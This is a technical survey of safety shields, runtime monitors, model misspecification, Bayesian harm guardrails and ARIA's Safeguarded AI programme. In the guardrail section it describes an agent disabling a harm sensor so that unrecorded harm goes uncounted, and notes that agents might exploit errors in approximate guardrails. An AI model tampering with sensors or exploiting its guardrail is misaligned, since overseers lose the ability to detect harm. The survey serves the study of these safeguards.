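| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

A shield with a 95% threshold can allow a policy that fails in 40% of runs. It checks only a limited number of steps ahead and ignores the risk the agent has already taken, so small permitted risks can add up.

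*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains the shield itself as a neural network. The shield learns, entirely inside the model, to avoid both failures and states where an ensemble's predictions are too uncertain. New data enlarge the region where the ensemble's uncertainty is low, so the next shield can allow more actions. On a cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, the method had at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established safe learning algorithms. As with other ensemble methods, safety in the real system depends on the unproven assumption that the ensemble is accurate where its uncertainty is low.

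### When caution keeps the agent where it started

A method can be safe and never learn anything useful. SafeOpt sometimes never began to explore, even with the correct norm bound. Methods that use transition models can also fail to explore if the worst case for every new policy exceeds the limit, and more runs with the initial policy may not help. The builders then need a better prior model, a more cautious initial policy that leaves more room below the limit, or data from a test site.

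A safe policy can also be out of reach because unsafe policies lie between it and the starting policy. Suppose the robot can pass a pillar safely on the left or on the right. If it starts with a policy that passes on the left and changes its steering gradually, it has to go through policies that hit the pillar before it can pass on the right. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues therefore compares the final policy only with policies that can be reached from the initial ones along a continuous path of safe policies. It does not guarantee that the agent will find the right-hand route, even if that route is much better.

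Caution can even make the final policy less safe. In a test by Brorholt and colleagues, an aircraft had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random. The agent found an imperfect route early and collected most of its data there. The intervals for other routes stayed wide, so the shield rated those routes as more dangerous and kept the agent on the familiar one, even though a safer route might have existed. A shield computed from the best model in the intervals let the agent explore more.

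Brorholt and colleagues also found that when the shield applied to every action, the agent stopped trying new ones once it had an acceptable route. In two of the five environments, this kept it from finding better routes. Their standard algorithm therefore takes a random action, unchecked by the shield, 5% of the time. In a 100-step run, the probability of at least one unchecked action is 99.4%.

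## When the real system lies outside the model

Every certificate so far starts from a set of models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The δ accounts for unlucky data but not for model misspecification, where the true system was never among the models the builders considered. More data of the same kind cannot correct this. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that formal proofs in general hold in the ideal model, and that what they imply for the real world depends on how well the model describes it.

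### A narrow set in the wrong place

Suppose the robot's wheels slip more often in humid weather, with a slip probability q of 0.0005 per move on dry days and 0.02 on humid days. The builders don't know this, and their model has no variable for humidity. They test during two dry weeks and count 50 slips in 100,000 moves. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for q is 0.00037 to 0.00066, so they certify that fewer than 0.7% of ten-move runs along the ledge end in a fall. On humid days, the actual rate is 18%.

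The statistics are correct because the interval contains the value of q during the tests. Ten times as much dry-weather data would narrow the interval to between 0.00046 and 0.00055. This would make the builders more certain of their result without reducing how often the robot falls on humid days.

Testing in all weathers helps, but a model without humidity can still be wrong about safety. If one day in ten is humid, the average slip probability is 0.00245, and with enough data the interval narrows around that value. Suppose the robot can recover from one slip but falls if it slips twice in a run. With a constant q of 0.00245, it falls in 0.027% of runs. In reality, slips cluster on humid days, and it falls in 0.16% of runs, about six times as often. More data can't close this gap, because humidity is a hidden state and the model treats every move as independent of it.

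Bayesian methods have the same problem. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note that if the truth is missing from the model class and the data are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, which are roughly those that predict the data best. Here the best-predicting theory is a constant q of 0.00245, which is wrong every day.

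If the builders suspect that humidity matters, they can measure it and add it to the state, or plan every day as if it were humid. A condition nobody has thought of is harder to handle. A test of 3,000 moves in one afternoon contains 3,000 observations of the wheels but only one of that day's conditions. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of days bring an unknown danger, the builders would need to test on about 300 separate days, chosen in the same way as the days of use, and have no trouble on any of them.

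The system can also change after certification, sometimes because of the certified machine. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. If other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars, that record no longer reflects the traffic the car will meet.

### Allowing for drift

Slow changes, such as tyre wear, are the easiest to include. The builders assume a limit ρ on how much q can rise in a day and widen the confidence set accordingly. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 test moves a day and has not slipped in the last W days. With 95% confidence, the average q over those days is at most about 3/(1,000W). The data are on average (W + 1)/2 days old, so today's q is at most

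3/(1,000W) + ρ(W + 1)/2.

The table uses a drift limit of 0.00001 per day.

| Days of data without a slip | Bound on q if it is constant | Bound on today's q if it can drift |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00037 | 0.00042 |
| 24 | 0.00012 | 0.00025 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.00053 |

With drift, old data eventually make the bound worse. The bound is lowest here with a window of about 24 days, which the builders have to fix in advance. Even unlimited testing at this rate can't bring the bound below 0.00025. If the drift limit is ten times higher, the best bound rises to about 0.0008.

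Such a certificate also expires if testing stops, because the bound on q then rises by 0.00001 every day. A certificate that requires q to stay below 0.001 lasts 75 days. Like the norm bound for Gaussian processes, ρ has to come from outside the data. A value of ρ that suits tyre wear does not cover a spilled drink, which can change q fortyfold in a second.

### What a monitor can detect in time

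A runtime monitor compares the model's predictions with new observations while the robot works. It can use the betting game behind confidence sequences. Suppose the certificate requires q to be at most 0.001, and a gambler bets that it is 0.02. Each slip multiplies the gambler's capital by 20, and each move without a slip reduces it by about 2%. If the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20 times its starting value, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%.

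But if every slip beside the ledge causes a fall, the monitor can detect the danger only from falls. Even if the game starts at the moment the floor becomes slippery, one fall is enough to trigger the alarm only if it happens on the first move. Otherwise, the alarm requires a second fall.

A monitor can give a warning before any harm if the change also affects something harmless. Suppose the wheels always slide a little, averaging 2 millimetres per move on a dry floor and 4 millimetres on a humid day, with a standard deviation of 0.5 millimetres in both cases. An alarm set at 3.5 millimetres goes off on 84% of humid moves and about 0.1% of dry ones. If the robot stops safely at the first alarm, its chance of falling in a ten-move run on a humid day drops from 18% to about 2.4%, assuming the size of the slide and the chance of a fall are otherwise unrelated.

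The remaining 2.4% comes mostly from falls on the first move, before the monitor has any readings. Without a sensor that looks ahead, a monitor also cannot detect a change in a place the robot has not yet reached, such as oil on the last metre of the route.

An early alarm is useful only if a safe response still exists. Stopping relies on the brakes, which may also work less well on a humid floor. In its self-driving car example, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore includes a monitor that checks the model's assumptions during operation and switches to a backup system if they fail. The backup has to meet fewer safety rules, and its model assumes less about the surroundings. The quadrotor in an earlier experiment responded similarly to an unexpected fan by retreating, which it had room to do.

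### Proofs for several models at once

The builders can also prepare models of several ways the physical system might behave before the robot starts. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) begin with a finite set of candidate models. Each consists of differential equations for the physical system, a control program and a computer-checked proof that the program keeps the system safe if the equations are right. The theorem prover KeYmaera X turns each model into two tests that run during operation. One checks whether the proof permits an action, and the other checks whether what just happened is consistent with the model.

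At every step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It removes every model that cannot explain the last transition.
2. It finds the actions that are safe under all the remaining models.
3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm chooses among those actions.

If one of the initial models is accurate, the algorithm never removes it, so every action taken is safe under the true model. The guarantee has no failure probability δ because each candidate model specifies exactly which outcomes are possible, sometimes more than one, and an accurate model always permits the observed transition. The theorem also assumes that in every state at least one action is safe under all the remaining models.

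Removing candidate models gives the agent more freedom, so an active version of the algorithm sometimes requires a safe action whose result will contradict at least one candidate. If every state has such an action for each wrong model, the agent eventually eliminates all the wrong models with probability 1.

For the robot, the candidate models could describe three floors, on which full braking decelerates it at 1, 0.6 or 0.3 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs 12.5, 20.8 or 41.7 centimetres to stop, so it starts by keeping at least 41.7 centimetres from the ledge. A brake test then shows a deceleration close to 1 metre per second squared, which rules out the other two models, and the robot may now drive as close as 12.5 centimetres.

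This guarantee can fail in two ways. If the floor turns humid while the robot is 13 centimetres from the ledge, the next braking manoeuvre contradicts the one remaining model, but too late, because the robot now needs 20.8 centimetres to stop. If the floor is oily from the start and allows a deceleration of only 0.2 metres per second squared, none of the candidate models is right. The robot would then need 62.5 centimetres to stop, which is more than any of its proofs require. A first brake test 45 centimetres from the ledge would reveal the error, but the robot would fall. At 0.1 metres per second, it would need only 2.5 centimetres to stop. Testing slowly and far from danger is therefore worthwhile even when the candidates seem to cover everything, provided that the brakes behave similarly at both speeds.

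Fulton and Platzer generate models systematically to reduce the risk that the candidates don't include an accurate one. One of their methods adds a disturbance to the equations and adjusts the controller and its proof to match. Another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle, and a third learns linear equations from earlier data. These methods cover the errors that engineers can foresee.

They tested the approach on simulated cruise control, in which an unknown factor multiplied every acceleration command. Over 1,000 training episodes of up to 100 steps, the algorithm had no crashes, while an earlier method based on a single model had 204 and earned less reward. The factor stayed constant within each episode but could change between episodes. An agent facing such changes has to restore the full set of candidate models each time, because a model that was wrong in one episode may be right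 in the next. In a second experiment, a car passed through an intersection and then a pedestrian crossing, and the algorithm restored the full set between the two. Both experiments supplied the correct model in advance, so they confirm the theorem but don't show how often engineers would think of the right candidates.

### From a robot to a general AI system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the same kind of argument for AI systems in general, including systems more capable than people. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does. In this framework, the world model must cover every potential future effect that matters to the specification, and should preferably overestimate the range of possible effects rather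 than miss one.

It ranks world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with all assumptions hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
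| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

A neural network that predicts the robot's next state is only at level 1. A system can combine several levels, for example by using a very strong model of its own sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

The framework includes model uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over n steps falls to (1 − ε)ⁿ, as in the simulation lemma, but the value of ε still has to be justified.

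### A bound on harm from competing theories

Bengio and colleagues propose a way to handle uncertainty about the world model. Their system uses a countable collection of theories, each of which predicts both the observations and the probability that a proposed action causes harm. It assigns each theory a prior weight and updates the weights with Bayes' rule. They aim to bound the probability of harm under the true theory without knowing which theory is true.

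For independent data, a simple rule provably gives an upper bound on the true harm probability after enough observations. The rule multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the harm probability that theory predicts, selects the theory with the largest product, and uses its harm probability as the bound. The theorem does not give the number of observations needed, so a user cannot tell from it when the bound becomes valid.

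Their second result does not need independent data and holds from the start:

1. As data arrive, the inverse of the true theory's weight does not rise on average. By Ville's inequality, the true theory's weight therefore has at most a δ chance of ever falling below δ times its prior weight.
2. The system ranks the theories by weight. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
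3. The combined weight is never more than 1, so the system keeps every theory with a weight of at least α. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. The highest harm probability predicted by any theory in the set is then at least as high as the true one.

The result is a confidence sequence of whole theories, and the guardrail rejects an action if any theory in the set predicts too much harm.

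For example, suppose three theories have weights of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 and predict harm with probabilities of 0.1%, 2% and 60%. Their weighted average is about 0.3%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action under a limit of 1%. If the true theory had a prior weight of 1/1,000 and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. With α = 0.00004, the set includes the third theory, so the bound is 60% and a guardrail that uses the bound rejects the action.

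The true theory must have a prior weight above zero, and choosing α requires a lower limit on that weight. If the true theory is missing, no α is small enough. A countable list of theories may not contain even the robot's true slip probability, which can be any number in a continuous range. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit in a theory's description, a true theory 100 bits long would have a prior weight of about 10⁻³⁰. To keep it, the system would also have to keep other theories with almost no support, some of which would predict harm from nearly any action.

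The theories must also define harm correctly. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory of when harm happens with a theory of when a sensor records it. While the sensor works, both fit the data equally well. If an agent disables the sensor, the second theory, which does not count unrecorded harm, starts to fit the data better. With a small enough α, both theories are likely to stay in the set until the sensor first fails. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can then try to prevent the first attempt.

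The experiments tested the guardrails on a game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode. The rewards depended on an unknown pattern of ten zeros and ones, so there were 1,024 possible theories, and the true one was always among them. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, guardrails with α near zero rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α near 1, they rejected few actions and the agent died often. Intermediate values performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For a 95% guarantee, the theorem requires α below about 0.00005, which is near zero, where the guardrails rejected almost every action.

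Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent many deaths when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action, because that risk adds up over an episode of up to 25 steps.

### People, specifications and computation

The most common objection is that nobody can build an accurate enough model of the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites the Perseverance rover's lander software. Engineers proved properties of the software's internal design, but the proof did not cover the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. Biology is even harder to model. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. For a chatbot, the modeller would not even know whose reactions to predict, since anyone might read or repost an answer.

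Proponents reply that many useful guarantees do not require a model of everything. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens, a much narrower requirement than proving that a new sequence is harmless to people. For human behaviour, it proposes a set of possible actions for each person, all of which the verifier must check. This resembles nature's choices in a robust MDP and can be just as pessimistic.

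Suppose a pedestrian standing one metre from a traffic lane may step out at any moment at 1.5 metres per second. An approaching car reacts instantly and can either brake at 7 metres per second squared or drive on. If we ignore the car's length, it can guarantee safety only up to about 34 kilometres per hour. If the set of possible behaviours also includes running at 3 metres per second, the limit drops to about 17. The guarantee doesn't depend on predicting what the pedestrian will do, but the car has to drive slowly even past people who stay where they are.

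A safety guarantee needs a more complete model of the world than a dangerous plan does, because the guarantee has to cover every route to harm, while the plan can succeed with an accurate model of a single route to its goal. This weakens a further reply, that accurate world models must be possible because an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans must itself have one. It may also be impossible for people to audit the system's own model.

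Proponents point out that any safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. *Formal Verification is Overrated* counters that someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and that the effort would be better spent studying specific threats directly. The disagreement is partly about how much an explicit assumption helps. In the humidity example, writing down "q is the same every day" would have let a reviewer question the assumption, but would not have shown that it was false.

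Even with a correct model, someone must still write the specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* acknowledges that "harm" is vague and that a measurable proxy may stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. It suggests using several specifications at once, or specifying the safety of a whole vehicle instead of each component, and expects AI to help find cases in which two proposed specifications differ. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a certificate leads people to expect safety even when its specification omits something important. Whoever writes the specification also decides which behaviour to permit, and rules taken from a company's policies may protect the company rather than its users.

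The third difficulty is that exact Bayesian updating over rich theories is usually computationally infeasible. Bengio and colleagues expect to approximate it with neural networks, and they list the resulting errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit them. A perfect guardrail is also impossible in principle. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can both block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one, for any nontrivial definition of danger that depends on what a program does. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some harmless ones, which is how the shields in earlier sections work.

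Computation is becoming less of an obstacle to finding proofs. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that a few hundred lines of trusted code can do the checking. An untrusted AI system can then search for the proof. However, faster proof search does not show that the world model is right.

### The UK programme and its change of direction

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is the largest test of these ideas named in this debate. Its original plan was to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on the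 programme's applications.

The plan changed that November. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected. The programme no longer needed its own team to develop specialised AI, because frontier models would probably gain many of the required abilities anyway. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof. International agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely.

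The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. It is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure, according to ARIA's page *Safeguarded AI*. It dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications, but the existing projects will run to completion. One of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listed 31 October 2026 as a further cut-off for cybersecurity proposals, with £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

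Software is a good place to start because a program's text is an almost exact model of what the program does. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. But the model can still be misspecified. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out.

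In the revised thesis, physical systems remain a later goal, with a controller, a monitor and a backup certified together. It also includes plans for tools that compare new observations with the mathematical model and report anomalies. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further by proposing agents that correct their model and repeat the verification as they learn. It presents this as a vision supported by early results on separate parts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority and says they are still hard to build.

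### Learned simulators as test tracks

Developers can also use a learned world model to test a robot or self-driving car without proving anything about it. A video model generates the camera images that would follow from the policy's actions, and the developers count how often the policy crashes. They can stage situations that would be dangerous or rare on a real road. This is a level 1 world model on the scale above, and the usual evidence for such a model is how closely its results agree with real tests.

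A simulator can match real outcomes in nearly every scenario and still miss the failures that matter for safety. Suppose a car drives 1,000 scenarios both in the simulator and on a test track, and crashes in eight of the real runs but none of the simulated ones. The outcomes agree in 99.2% of scenarios, even though the simulator missed every crash. A strong correlation between simulated and real scores would show that the simulator ranks policies well, but it would not put an upper bound on how often the best policy crashes.

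Paired runs can support a bound on the real crash probability if the scenarios are independent and represent later use. The simulator either reproduces a real crash or misses it, so the real crash probability is at most the simulated one plus the probability of a missed crash. If 300 pairs contain no missed crash, the probability of one is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Suppose six of those 300 real runs ended in crashes, all of which the simulator predicted, and a million further simulated runs put the simulated crash rate at 2%. The bound on the real rate is then about 3%, compared with 3.9% from the 300 real runs alone. If there were no crashes in either the real or the simulated runs, the bound would be about 1% with or without the simulated runs.

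Simulated runs are more useful for finding failures than for certifying safety. If a policy crashes in the simulator when a child runs out from behind a van, the developers can examine that case, repeat it with a dummy on a test track and correct the policy. This works even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the track test shows whether the danger is real. However many runs they make, though, the developers will not find failures in scenarios that the simulator cannot generate.
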